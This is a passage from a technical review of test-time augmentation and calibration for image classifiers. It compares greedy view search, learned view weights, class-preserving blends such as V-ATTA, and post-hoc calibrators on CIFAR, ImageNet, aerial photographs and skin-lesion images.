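On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the views were flipped and slightly shifted copies of the photographs. The calibrated negative log-likelihoods below are for ten model runs, except in the first column.

| Data and network | One network, clean input | One network, ten views | Ten networks, clean input | Ten networks, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.223 | 0.174 | 0.148 | 0.152 |
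| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 1.087 | 0.945 | 0.794 | 0.811 |

Single networks improved in every row, but deep ensembles stayed the same or became slightly worse. Augmentation also raised the VGG16 ensemble's CIFAR-10 error from 4.57% to 4.73%. Using 100 networks did not reverse this, although far fewer had been enough on ImageNet. The error of the 100-network VGG16 ensemble still rose from 4.39% to 4.55%.

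Ashukha and colleagues suggest that image size explains the difference. CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so shifting or flipping them produces few distinct views, while a large ImageNet photograph allows many. The predictions of ten separately trained networks already differ in useful ways, and a slightly shifted copy of the image seems to add more noise than information. Stronger alterations would add variety, but someone has to decide which ones a network can tolerate.

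### Searching for good views

Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Policy Search*, automated that choice. Their method, which other researchers have since applied to CT scans, builds a list of alterations for an already trained network:

1. Draw a pool of about 1,000 candidates. Each is a short chain of alterations, such as a rotation followed by a change of contrast, with fixed strengths.
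2. Run the network on every validation image under every candidate and store the probabilities.
3. Start from an empty list. At step $t$, work out for each candidate $s$ what the average would become if the list included it, $\bar{p}_t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\bar{p}_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,p_s$, and compute the calibrated log-likelihood of the result.
4. Add the candidate with the best score, and repeat step 3 until the list has the desired length.

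The search is greedy because it takes the best immediate addition at each step and never revises an earlier one. Chosen candidates stay in the pool, so the search can pick one again, which gives it more weight.

For CIFAR the pool held 1,101 candidates. Five hundred were chains of three strong alterations, with rotations of up to 60 degrees and shifts of up to two thirds of the image. Another 500 were chains of milder alterations, 100 changed the image little or not at all, and one was the unaltered image. A random crop and flip followed each candidate. Molchanov and colleagues searched on 5,000 images held out of training, then retrained the networks on the full training set and tested the list on new images. For ImageNet they used published networks, so they searched on one half of the public validation set and reported results on the other.

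They also ran the search with two more familiar objectives, accuracy and plain log-likelihood. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy in percent, followed by calibrated negative log-likelihood.

| Objective of the search | VGG16 | ResNet110 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.07 / 0.852 | 81.67 / 0.626 | 84.06 / 0.636 |
| Accuracy | 81.17 / 0.837 | 83.01 / 0.691 | 85.71 / 0.661 |
| Plain log-likelihood | 81.89 / 0.640 | 83.55 / 0.560 | 86.22 / 0.489 |
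| Calibrated log-likelihood | 82.21 / 0.623 | 83.54 / 0.552 | 86.44 / 0.479 |

Searching for augmentations that maximize accuracy gave the lowest accuracy of the three search objectives. On ResNet110 and WideResNet, it also gave worse probabilities than no augmentation, even after temperature scaling. Molchanov and colleagues attribute this to noise. Accuracy changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so many candidates score nearly the same on 5,000 images. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much probability the true class receives.

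The plain log-likelihood came much closer to the best results, but selecting by it excludes strong alterations whenever they leave the probabilities wrongly scaled, even if a single temperature would correct them. Ashukha (2022), in *Prior Knowledge for Deep Learning*, gives the same two reasons for preferring the calibrated log-likelihood.

### Stronger views need more company

Molchanov and colleagues found that reusing the training alterations at test time can work less well than plain crops and flips. Very strong alterations help in training because they stop the network from memorising its examples. At test time they make individual predictions worse, and averaging must offset that loss. The table shows the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where the clean input scores 0.852.

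| Views | Crops and flips | Training alterations, full strength | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.909 | 0.732 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.771 | 0.690 |
| 100 | 0.689 | 0.645 | 0.624 |

Averaging five strongly altered views gives worse results than no augmentation, but a hundred of them give better results than a hundred mildly altered ones, such as crops and flips. Extra crops and flips soon add little new information. Going from ten views to a hundred improves their score by only 0.025, compared with 0.126 for the strong alterations. The best strength therefore depends on how many times the user can run the model.

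The benefit of searching also depends on the dataset and the number of views. On CIFAR-100, VGG16 gains almost nothing from the search with five views, but gains 0.065 with a hundred. On ImageNet, where random crops already vary a lot, the search helps most with few views. It improves ResNet50 from 0.815 to 0.785 with five views, but only from 0.762 to 0.755 with twenty.

Stronger alterations also leave the probabilities further from the right scale, so they need more correction. Molchanov and colleagues averaged 100 views at each of a range of strengths and found that the gap between the plain and calibrated log-likelihood widened as strength increased. Networks trained with only crops and flips tolerated less strength, and their scores fell quickly as it increased. For these networks, the greedy search therefore chose the unaltered image much more often and made the other alterations roughly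 half as strong.

For every network they tested, the best temperature also fell as views were added. It varied little between samples of images, and its value on the validation set closely matched its value on the test images, so a user can fit it reliably. But a temperature fitted to 100 views will sharpen the probabilities too much if used with only five, and may make them overconfident.

Molchanov and colleagues also tested their lists, without repeating the search, on photographs corrupted with noise, blur or simulated bad weather. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the error of VGG16 fell from 36.8% with a single unaugmented view to 33.0% with 100 crops and flips and 30.8% with 100 searched views. On corrupted ImageNet images, 20 crops and flips made ResNet50 worse. Its mean corruption error, which divides its errors by those of an old reference network, rose from 0.687 to 0.701, whereas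 the searched views lowered it to 0.673. The corrupted ImageNet files are already cropped, so a further crop discards more of the picture than usual. These tests measured only errors, so they don't show whether a temperature fitted on clean images still suits the averaged probabilities on corrupted ones.

### What the extra runs buy

Averaging over $K$ views takes $K$ model runs for every prediction. ResNet50 needs about 4.1 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image, so 10 views need 41 billion and 32 views need 131 billion. Running the views in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. Temperature scaling needs no extra model runs.

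An ensemble of $K$ networks takes as much computation at prediction time as $K$ views through one network, but it also requires training and storing every network. Fifty ResNet50 networks hold about 1.3 billion weights, against 26 million for one. Test-time augmentation is therefore the more practical way to average when training takes a lot of computation or when the user has a finished model and cannot train more. If several networks already exist, giving each one its own view adds no computation. This helped on ImageNet with ten or more networks, but not for most of the CIFAR ensembles in the table above.

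The greedy search requires many model runs, but only once. On CIFAR, 1,101 candidates and 5,000 validation images require about 5.5 million runs. On ImageNet, roughly 1,000 candidates and 25,000 images require about 25 million, equivalent to twenty passes over the ImageNet training set. Selecting from the candidates requires no further runs because it uses stored probabilities. Molchanov and colleagues also found that a list chosen for one network can work on another. Lists from ResNet50 and two smaller EfficientNet networks still beat ordinary crops on the much larger EfficientNet-L2, so a user can search on a small network and apply the result to a big one. Transfer between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 reduced performance more than transfer between architectures, though the transferred lists still beat crops and flips.

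Running the model on extra views is worthwhile when the user needs it to separate easy cases from hard ones better, which temperature scaling cannot do. The ImageNet scores suggest that most of that gain comes from the first ten or twenty views. For ResNet50, crops and flips improved the calibrated score from 0.859 to 0.779 with ten views, and to 0.762 with twenty.

### Newer networks

Networks and training methods have changed in the more than six years since these experiments. *StableTTA* measured ordinary augmentation on ImageNet in 2026. Averaging probabilities over 32 flipped and cropped views raised the accuracy of a ResNet50 trained by a modern recipe from 80.86% to 81.19%. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, went from 81.07% to 81.45%. The ResNet50 of Ashukha and colleagues had gained 2.8 points from 50 views. Part of the difference comes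 from the crops, which were much milder in 2026, but the newer networks' logits also hardly change after a flip or a small crop. Stronger alterations, which were random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, lowered accuracy to 77.22% for ResNet50 and 80.39% for ViT-B/16.

*StableTTA* also tests a way to avoid the extra computation. It runs the main part of the network once, crops the resulting internal features instead of the photograph, and passes each crop through the small final layer. This raised the accuracy of an older ResNet50 from 76.13% to 77.46% with about 0.01% more computation. The gain was only 0.05 points for the smallest version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and accuracy fell slightly for two other strong networks. All of these results are for accuracy, so they do not show whether the probabilities improved.

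Hekler and colleagues found that current models such as ConvNeXt are underconfident. They did not test augmentation, but averaging over augmented views would make these models more underconfident if it lowered their confidence or raised their accuracy. An underconfident model needs a temperature fitted after averaging.

Distribution shift complicates this advice. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test photographs for the same classes, Hekler and colleagues found that ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images for current models and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for older ones. Because shift offsets underconfidence, a temperature that sharpens averaged predictions on the original images may sharpen them too much on shifted ones.

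## Learned weights that keep the predicted class: CIFAR and aerial photographs

Averaging over views makes a network more accurate when it corrects more predictions than it spoils. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) counted both kinds of change in *When and Why Test-Time Augmentation Works*. They ran four published networks on 30 views of each ImageNet photograph, one for each combination of two flips, five crops and three scales, and averaged the probabilities. Accuracy nearly always rose, but for ResNet-18 a little over a third of the predictions that changed were wrong afterwards.

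### How an average spoils a right answer

Crops appear to cause much of the damage. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, though many show several objects, or an object and its parts. A crop can enlarge one part, so averaging may change a correct "palace" to "dome". When the label names the part, the same shift towards small objects corrects the answer. Crops can also remove the detail that identifies a class. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes, averaging helped roses most, because their petal texture is visible in every crop. It harmed bougainvilleas most, because some crops miss their white stamens.

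More accurate networks gained less from averaging, and their predictions on the views agreed more often with their predictions on the clean input. More training data also reduced the gain. Shanmugam and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1,020 flower photographs and then on progressively more. With 60 to 70% more training images, the gain was close to zero.

A plain average gives a damaging crop as much influence as a harmless flip. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore fit a weight $\theta_m$ to each of the $M$ views on a validation set and combine the probabilities $p_m(x)$ as

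$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m \, p_m(x).$$

Suppose the clean photograph of the palace and its mirror image each give "palace" a probability of 0.6, while a tight crop gives it 0.1 and "dome" 0.9. The plain average for "palace" is 0.43, so the prediction changes to "dome". With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the average is 0.55 and the prediction stays "palace". *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) applies such weights to prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true one.

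The weights helped less than the example suggests. The supplement to the revised paper, *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2022), reports accuracy for the 30 views and for a wider set of 128, which includes rotations, blurs and changes of colour. On ImageNet, 128 views raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.53% to 75.87% with a plain average and to 76.33% with learned weights. With the 30 milder views, the plain average did as well as the weights. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a small network fell from 74.17% to 73.33% with a plain average of 128 views and to 73.05% with learned weights.

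One reason may be that each view has the same weight for every image, although a crop that leads to a wrong prediction for one photograph can correct the prediction for another. Shanmugam and colleagues also tried to learn when to use the clean prediction for an image instead of the average. On Flowers-102 this was not significantly better than always using one or the other, and they concluded that it needed too much labelled data to be practical.

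### Blending with the clean prediction

Conde and colleagues replace that learned decision with a fixed rule: the combined prediction must always name the same class as the clean one. Accuracy then cannot change, and the views affect only the probabilities. Their method has two versions. V-ATTA (vector adaptive test-time augmentation) learns one weight for each type of alteration, such as cropping or brightening, and works as follows:

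1. Run the network on the clean input to get the probabilities $p^0$, and on one or more views of each of $m$ types of alteration.
2. Average the logits of the views of type $i$ into a single list $z^i$.
3. Multiply each list by its weight $w_i$, apply the softmax and average over the types:

$$q = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{softmax}(w_i z^i)$$

4. Blend the result with the clean prediction, starting from a learned upper limit $\omega^*$ between 0 and 1:

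$$p(\omega) = (1-\omega)\, p^0 + \omega\, q, \qquad \omega = \omega^*$$

5. If the blend predicts a different class from $p^0$, lower $\omega$ by 0.01 and repeat step 4 until the classes match.

(The published formula omits the division by $m$, which is needed for the probabilities to sum to one.) The last step approximates the largest $\omega$ up to $\omega^*$ that keeps the predicted class. Such a value always exists, because $\omega = 0$ gives the clean prediction.

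In a two-class example, the clean prediction is (0.55, 0.45), the aggregated prediction $q$ is (0.30, 0.70), and the learned limit on $\omega$, the weight given to $q$, is 0.8. At $\omega = 0.8$, the first class gets $0.2 \times 0.55 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.35$, so the predicted class would change. In general the first class gets $0.55 - 0.25\,\omega$, which is at least one half only if $\omega \le 0.2$. The method therefore lowers $\omega$ to 0.2, and the output is (0.50, 0.50).

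The cut discards information about how much the views' predictions differ from the clean input's. If $q$ had been (0.05, 0.95), the blend would have fallen to 0.1 and the output would again have been an even split.

The weights also work differently from those of Shanmugam and colleagues, where a weight of zero removes a view. V-ATTA multiplies logits by the weights, so each weight acts as an inverse temperature, and a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 2. A weight of zero gives all classes the same probability for that view, which pulls the average towards uniform. A weight above 1 sharpens the probabilities, which can offset some of the confidence lost in averaging.

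M-ATTA, the matrix version, has a separate weight for each class within each type of alteration, so it can change which class leads. For example, weights of 1 and 1.2 turn two classes' logits of 2.0 and 1.8 into 2.0 and 2.16. M-ATTA can thus learn to adjust for a network's errors on one class when the image is brighter, for instance. With four types of alteration, M-ATTA has 40 weights on CIFAR-10 and 400 on CIFAR-100, while V-ATTA has four on any dataset. Both also have the blend limit.

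### The experiments

Conde and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the Aerial Image Dataset, a collection of aerial photographs labelled by type of scene. The networks classified 94.21%, 72.78% and 93.40% of the test images correctly, respectively. Each validation set had 1,000 images. The test sets had 9,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for the aerial photographs.

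The views came from four alterations: a horizontal flip, a random crop to about 80% of the image, a random change in brightness and a random change in contrast. Conde and colleagues combined these into eight augmentation policies of six to 16 views, usually with one flip and five random versions of each of the other alterations. For each policy, they fitted the weights and the blend limit by minimising the negative log-likelihood on the validation set. They then chose the policy with the best Brier score on that set.

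The table shows results on the test images. The Brier score is the top-class version, which compares the confidence with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 Brier | Aerial ECE | Aerial Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.0367 | 0.0438 | 0.1325 | 0.1599 | 0.0306 | 0.0481 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0119 | 0.0390 | 0.0241 | 0.1364 | 0.0300 | 0.0493 |
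| Isotonic regression | 0.0069 | 0.0396 | 0.0192 | 0.1352 | 0.0158 | 0.0476 |
| Histogram binning | 0.0112 | 0.0462 | 0.0135 | 0.1412 | 0.0138 | 0.0467 |
| Adaptive-TTA | 0.0136 | 0.0373 | 0.0256 | 0.1292 | 0.0203 | 0.0363 |
| M-ATTA | 0.0090 | 0.0371 | 0.0274 | 0.1350 | 0.0232 | 0.0263 |
| V-ATTA | 0.0130 | 0.0358 | 0.0187 | 0.1270 | 0.0221 | 0.0278 |

On CIFAR-100, V-ATTA cut the ECE from 0.1325 to 0.0187. Temperature scaling reached 0.0241, and histogram binning, a simple calibrator that needs no extra model runs, had the lowest ECE at 0.0135. V-ATTA had the best Brier score at 0.1270, followed by temperature scaling at 0.1364 and histogram binning at 0.1412.

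Every method in the table keeps the predicted classes, so accuracy cannot explain these differences. Calibration explains little of them, because squaring a typical gap of 0.0135 between confidence and accuracy gives only about 0.0002, whereas V-ATTA and histogram binning differ by 0.014. The rest must come from refinement, meaning that V-ATTA is more reliable than histogram binning at giving right answers high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. This fits the earlier argument that views carry information a calibrator cannot recover from a single output.

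On the aerial photographs, temperature scaling barely changed the ECE and worsened the Brier score from 0.0481 to 0.0493, but it improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.305 to 0.262. Minimising that loss softens all predictions to reduce the penalty for a few very confident mistakes, and here it probably lowered confidence too much on the many correct answers. V-ATTA and M-ATTA almost halved the Brier score, to 0.0278 and 0.0263.

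The choice of alterations mattered most on the aerial photographs. V-ATTA's test Brier score was between 0.027 and 0.030 with each of the six policies that included crops, but 0.049 and 0.052 with the two that did not, which is worse than no calibration. On the CIFAR datasets, V-ATTA did worst with the two policies that lacked a flip, but by a smaller margin. An aerial photograph of a forest or a beach probably shows the same kind of scene in any crop, while a crop of a tiny CIFAR photograph can lose part of the object. The bad policies could be identified in advance from their validation scores, so the selection step kept them out of the reported results.

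The comparison omits an important baseline, a plain average of the same views followed by a single temperature. That order worked best for ensembles. The results therefore show that views help calibration, but not that learned weights or the class-keeping rule are better than this simpler method. Conde and colleagues also tested only one network per dataset, so small differences, such as the ECE of 0.0187 for V-ATTA against 0.0192 for isotonic regression, mean little.

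V-ATTA used 6 augmented views on CIFAR-10 and 11 on each of the other datasets, while M-ATTA used 16 on every dataset. Including the clean input, each prediction took 7 or 12 model runs with V-ATTA and 17 with M-ATTA, compared with one for temperature scaling.

### Fitting on ECE

Adaptive-TTA in the table is the predecessor of V-ATTA. Conde and Premebida (2022) introduced it, along with the blend and its reduction in steps of 0.01. They fitted one weight per type of alteration, plus the blend limit, by minimising the ECE directly over 15 bins. In their own tests, the method had a better Brier score than temperature scaling on all three datasets.

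Weights fitted by minimising ECE inherit that measure's weaknesses, and with only 1,000 images they can overfit to how the images happen to fall into bins. V-ATTA has the same number of parameters as Adaptive-TTA but minimises the negative log-likelihood instead. It had the better Brier score on all three datasets and even a lower ECE on both CIFAR datasets. These results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because V-ATTA also weights logits where Adaptive-TTA weights probabilities, and the two sometimes used different policies.

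### Overfitting

M-ATTA did better than V-ATTA on every validation set but worse on both CIFAR test sets. The table gives the Brier scores for the chosen policies.

| Data | M-ATTA, validation | V-ATTA, validation | M-ATTA, test | V-ATTA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0362 | 0.0402 | 0.0371 | 0.0358 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1065 | 0.1240 | 0.1350 | 0.1270 |
| Aerial photographs | 0.0247 | 0.0310 | 0.0263 | 0.0278 |

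This is overfitting, because the weights adapt to peculiarities of the validation images that new images do not share. The problem was worst on CIFAR-100, where M-ATTA fitted 400 weights to 1,000 images, or about ten images per class. V-ATTA has at most four weights, so it was much less able to fit noise.

To see whether more validation data would help, Conde and colleagues moved CIFAR images from the test set to the validation set, 500 at a time, until the validation set held 5,000. On CIFAR-10, M-ATTA overtook V-ATTA with roughly 2,500 to 4,000 validation images. On CIFAR-100, it improved a little but remained worse than V-ATTA. Each step also changed the test set, so small differences between validation sizes may reflect which test images remained.

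Shanmugam and colleagues had seen the same failure in accuracy. When they learned one weight for each pair of view and class, which means 128,000 weights for 128 views and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell to 70.35%, five points below the network without augmentation. One weight per view raised accuracy slightly. On Flowers-102, however, the weights per class worked best for all four networks. Shanmugam and colleagues attribute this to the plentiful validation data there and to particular alterations suiting particular flowers.

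Other calibrators can overfit too. Conde and colleagues also tested Dirichlet calibration, which recombines the log-probabilities of all classes through a fitted matrix. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the matrix has 10,000 entries, and the method lowered accuracy by 2.45 percentage points and made the negative log-likelihood worse than with no calibrator. A user without several thousand labelled images should therefore start with one weight per type of alteration.

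### Shifted test sets

Conde and colleagues then tested the same fitted weights on data unlike the validation images. In one test, they added random noise and blur to the CIFAR-10 test images. In the other, they ran the aerial network on 1,000 photographs from the UC Merced Land Use Dataset, in the ten classes it shares with the original aerial dataset.

| Method | Noisy CIFAR-10 ECE | Noisy CIFAR-10 Brier | UC Merced ECE | UC Merced Brier |
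|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.3132 | 0.3083 | 0.3064 | 0.3170 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.2239 | 0.2452 | 0.2000 | 0.2624 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1998 | 0.2282 | 0.2393 | 0.2752 |
| M-ATTA | 0.2058 | 0.2224 | 0.2058 | 0.2657 |
| V-ATTA | 0.2054 | 0.2264 | 0.1897 | 0.2519 |

V-ATTA had the best ECE and Brier score on the UC Merced photographs, and M-ATTA had the best Brier score on the noisy ones. But no method made the probabilities trustworthy. At an ECE of about 0.2, confidence still differed from accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, roughly ten times as much as on ordinary test images. The lead over simple calibrators also shrank. On the UC Merced photographs, temperature scaling came within about 0.01 of V-ATTA's ECE with a twelfth of the computation.

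Another test gave aerial photographs to the CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-10 images to the aerial network. A good model should spread its probabilities widely on such inputs, which means high entropy. V-ATTA and M-ATTA raised entropy about as much as temperature scaling did, and isotonic regression raised it most, so the extra model runs brought no advantage here.

### What keeping the class costs

The rule guarantees, on any data, that the views will never change a correct prediction to a wrong one. This matters to someone who has already checked a model's accuracy and wants to change only its probabilities. However, the rule also prevents the views from correcting a wrong prediction. With a plain average of the 30 views in the supplement to *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.78% to 76.91% for ResNet-50 and from 69.66% to 72.45% for InceptionV3. The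 class-keeping rule would have left both networks at their original accuracy after the same number of model runs.

Keeping the class can also limit calibration. Suppose that in a two-class problem the views would change the clean prediction on 4% of inputs, and that the clean prediction is right on only 35% of these. The rule sets the confidence on all of them to 0.50, the lowest possible value for a predicted class, so these predictions remain overconfident by 0.15. Switching to the other class would be right on 65% of these inputs and raise overall accuracy by 1.2 points. If the clean prediction were right on most of them, switching would lower accuracy.

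To find out which case applies, the user can count how many predictions on labelled validation images the average corrects and how many it makes wrong. If it corrects clearly more than it makes wrong, a plain average with a temperature fitted afterwards gains accuracy that V-ATTA gives up. DualTTA, a compromise that Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) devised in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, lets the class change only when the aggregated prediction is clearly more confident than the prediction on the unaltered image.

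## A skin cancer classifier tested at other hospitals

V-ATTA has to learn its weights from labelled images, and its lead over simple calibrators shrank on photographs from another source. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, did without learned weights. They took an ordinary post-hoc calibrator, added an average over four views with fixed settings, and tested the combination on skin cancer classifiers at hospitals that had supplied no training images. (Hekler and Buettner are also co-authors of the later study of underconfident ImageNet models.)

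### Calibrators under shift

A post-hoc calibrator can fail when a new camera or different lighting makes the images unlike those in the validation set. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2021) tested this on altered test images, with changes ranging from mild to severe enough to reduce accuracy to chance level. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 from 0.323 to 0.158, which is still very high. It made the ECE worse for two of seven ImageNet networks.

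Tomani and colleagues then added random noise of ten different strengths to the validation images before fitting the calibrator. This cut the VGG19 network's ECE to 0.053, but with temperature scaling, the ImageNet version's ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093. The approach alters only the validation images, so each prediction still takes one model run. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner instead alter the test image.

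### The algorithm

1. Fit a calibrator $c$ in the usual way, on the network's predictions for clean validation images.
2. Run the network on the clean test image $x_0$ and on four random views $x_1, \dots, x_4$.
3. Average the five lists of logits and apply the calibrator to the mean:

$$\hat{p} = c\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=0}^{4} f(x_t)\right)$$

Each view may combine a horizontal flip, a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a zoom of up to 10%, a small change of brightness and a slight warp. Hekler and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset and network, so the method needs no labelled data beyond what the calibrator uses. However, each prediction requires running the model five times.

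The algorithm fits the calibrator to single predictions but applies it to averages. With temperature scaling, dividing the mean logits by $T$ gives the same result as dividing each view's logits by $T$ and then averaging. The method is therefore equivalent to calibrating before averaging, the order that left Rahaman and Thiery's ensembles underconfident.

Suppose the temperature fitted on clean images is 1.5, and the clean input and four views of one photograph give melanoma log odds of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The clean input alone would get a probability of 0.88 (log odds of $3.0 / 1.5 = 2$). The mean log odds are 1.8, which give 0.77 at the same temperature. If the network is right on 88% of such photographs, the averaged prediction is underconfident by 11 percentage points. A temperature of 0.9, fitted to averages, would have given 0.88. Mild views usually disagree less than these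 do, and averaging logits lowers confidence less than averaging probabilities, so the real underconfidence is probably smaller. Isotonic regression fitted to single predictions carries the same risk, because it replaces an average of 0.80 with the frequency at which single predictions of 0.80 were right.

### The experiments

The main task was to tell melanomas from nevi (benign moles) in photographs taken through a skin microscope. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. The 6,892 images came from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, and exactly half showed melanomas. Hekler and colleagues set aside 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They also tested the classifiers on 830 images from New York and 295 from Sydney, which differed in camera and processing.

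The researchers fine-tuned nine convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: five ResNets, two DenseNets and two VGG networks. They calibrated each network with four methods, with and without test-time augmentation. The methods were temperature scaling; ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes three fixed temperatures using fitted weights; isotonic regression; and a version of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted class. They also tested the same networks and calibrators on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using both ordinary images and images altered by one of 95 artificial corruptions (19 types at five levels of severity).

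The table shows the results on the 1,000 test images from the training hospitals, averaged over the nine networks. ECE is in percent.

| Calibrator | ECE, clean input | ECE, five runs | Brier, clean input | Brier, five runs | NLL, clean input | NLL, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.343 | 0.317 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.343 | 0.317 |
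| Isotonic regression | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.212 | 0.199 | 0.416 | 0.387 |
| Class-preserving isotonic regression | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.212 | 0.195 | 0.358 | 0.323 |

Augmentation raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9%. With every calibrator, it improved the Brier score and negative log-likelihood but raised the ECE. On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell with all four calibrators, for example from 0.6% to 0.4% with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, it fell with two and rose slightly with the other two. Across the three datasets, augmentation lowered the ECE in six of twelve comparisons.

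The increase on skin images is small. With 1,000 images in 20 bins, a perfectly calibrated two-class model of this accuracy would have an ECE of about 2.5% by chance alone, so all four calibrators were already close to the lowest value the test could show. The four increases also come from the same networks, views and test images, so they are not independent evidence. One would expect ECE to increase when a calibrator fitted to single predictions is applied to averaged ones, but Hekler and colleagues do not report whether the averaged predictions were underconfident.

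### How the scores can disagree

A proper score can improve while calibration gets worse because it also rewards accuracy. *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits such a score into three terms: miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the score of a forecaster who gives every case the same base rate. Applying this to the event "the prediction is right" separates out the effect of accuracy, because the base rate is then the accuracy $a$. For a two-class problem,

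$$\mathrm{Brier} = 2\,\bigl[\,a(1-a) - D + C\,\bigr].$$

Here $C$ is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy at that confidence. $D$ is the variance of that accuracy across confidence levels. It is large when the model is nearly always right at high confidence and often wrong at low confidence. The factor of 2 arises because the Brier score counts the error on both classes.

With temperature scaling, the accuracy term $2a(1-a)$ falls by 0.026, from 0.254 to 0.228, when accuracy rises from 85.1% to 86.9%. The Brier score fell by only 0.019, so the other two terms together worsened by about 0.007. The ECE values suggest that calibration accounts for only about 0.001 of this. The rest is lost discrimination, partly because there were fewer wrong answers to separate from the right ones. These figures are rough because they use averages over nine networks, but they suggest that the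 accuracy gain explains the whole improvement in the Brier score. V-ATTA's Brier gains, by contrast, came with no change in accuracy.

Hekler and colleagues describe the results more favourably. They count the Brier score and negative log-likelihood as calibration metrics, call the ECE results "competitive", and list among their contributions better calibration under shift "without compromising on in-distribution calibration". That is a fair summary for CIFAR-10. On the skin images, the method made the classifiers more accurate, but their calibration was no better or slightly worse.

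### Results under shift

The evidence is stronger on the corrupted CIFAR images. Calibration error increased with the severity of the corruption for every method, but each calibrator had a lower ECE and Brier score with augmentation. On CIFAR-100, augmentation lowered the ECE for all 19 types of corruption. Averaging probably helps here because corruption made the networks overconfident.

For New York and Sydney, Hekler and colleagues report the Brier score and negative log-likelihood but not the ECE. Both scores improved with every calibrator, and augmentation with ensemble temperature scaling did best. Accuracy affects both scores, so these improvements do not show that calibration improved. Later papers nevertheless repeat the claim that it did. *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification* (May, Caton and Dondio, 2026) cites the 2023 experiments as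 showing better calibration of melanoma classifiers under distribution shift.

### Referral by confidence threshold

A clinic could use the classifier's answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refer every other case to a dermatologist. Hekler and colleagues simulated this for one network, a ResNet34, on the New York images. Each cell gives the number of predictions kept, out of 830, and their accuracy.

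| Threshold | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 816 (71.2%) | 794 (71.5%) | 787 (73.7%) |
| 0.70 | 786 (71.8%) | 676 (74.1%) | 674 (75.2%) |
| 0.80 | 760 (72.6%) | 540 (75.2%) | 540 (78.7%) |
| 0.90 | 711 (73.3%) | 330 (80.6%) | 310 (83.2%) |
| 0.95 | 666 (74.3%) | 130 (83.8%) | 119 (85.7%) |

At a threshold of 0.80, both calibrated versions kept 540 cases and referred 290. Of the 540 answers, 134 were wrong without augmentation and 115 were wrong with it. Hekler and colleagues put the gain in accuracy at about 3% for each threshold, but it ranged from 1.1 to 4.0 percentage points across the nine thresholds they tested.

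Temperature scaling alone also seems to raise accuracy at every threshold, but only because it keeps fewer cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that accuracy at a fixed number of kept cases depends on how the model ranks them, so a calibrator that preserves the ranking cannot improve that accuracy. With two classes, temperature scaling always preserves the ranking. In line with this, the uncalibrated network was right on 74.3% of its 666 most confident cases, and the temperature-scaled one on 74.1% of its 676 most confident. Averaging can change both the ranking and the answers, and with augmentation, accuracy on the 674 most confident cases was 75.2%. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that temperature scaling barely improved selection, while deep ensembles improved it most.

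The counts also give a check on calibration in New York, because every prediction's confidence lies between two neighbouring thresholds and the numbers kept at all nine therefore limit the possible mean confidence. For predictions above 0.55, mean confidence was at least 92% without a calibrator, while accuracy was 71.2%. With temperature scaling, mean confidence was at least 81.7% and accuracy was 71.5%. With augmentation, they were at least 81.4% and 73.7%. Temperature scaling therefore removed about half of the overconfidence. Augmentation removed roughly two more points, almost entirely by raising accuracy, and left a gap of at least 7.7 points. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 14% of the remaining answers were still wrong.

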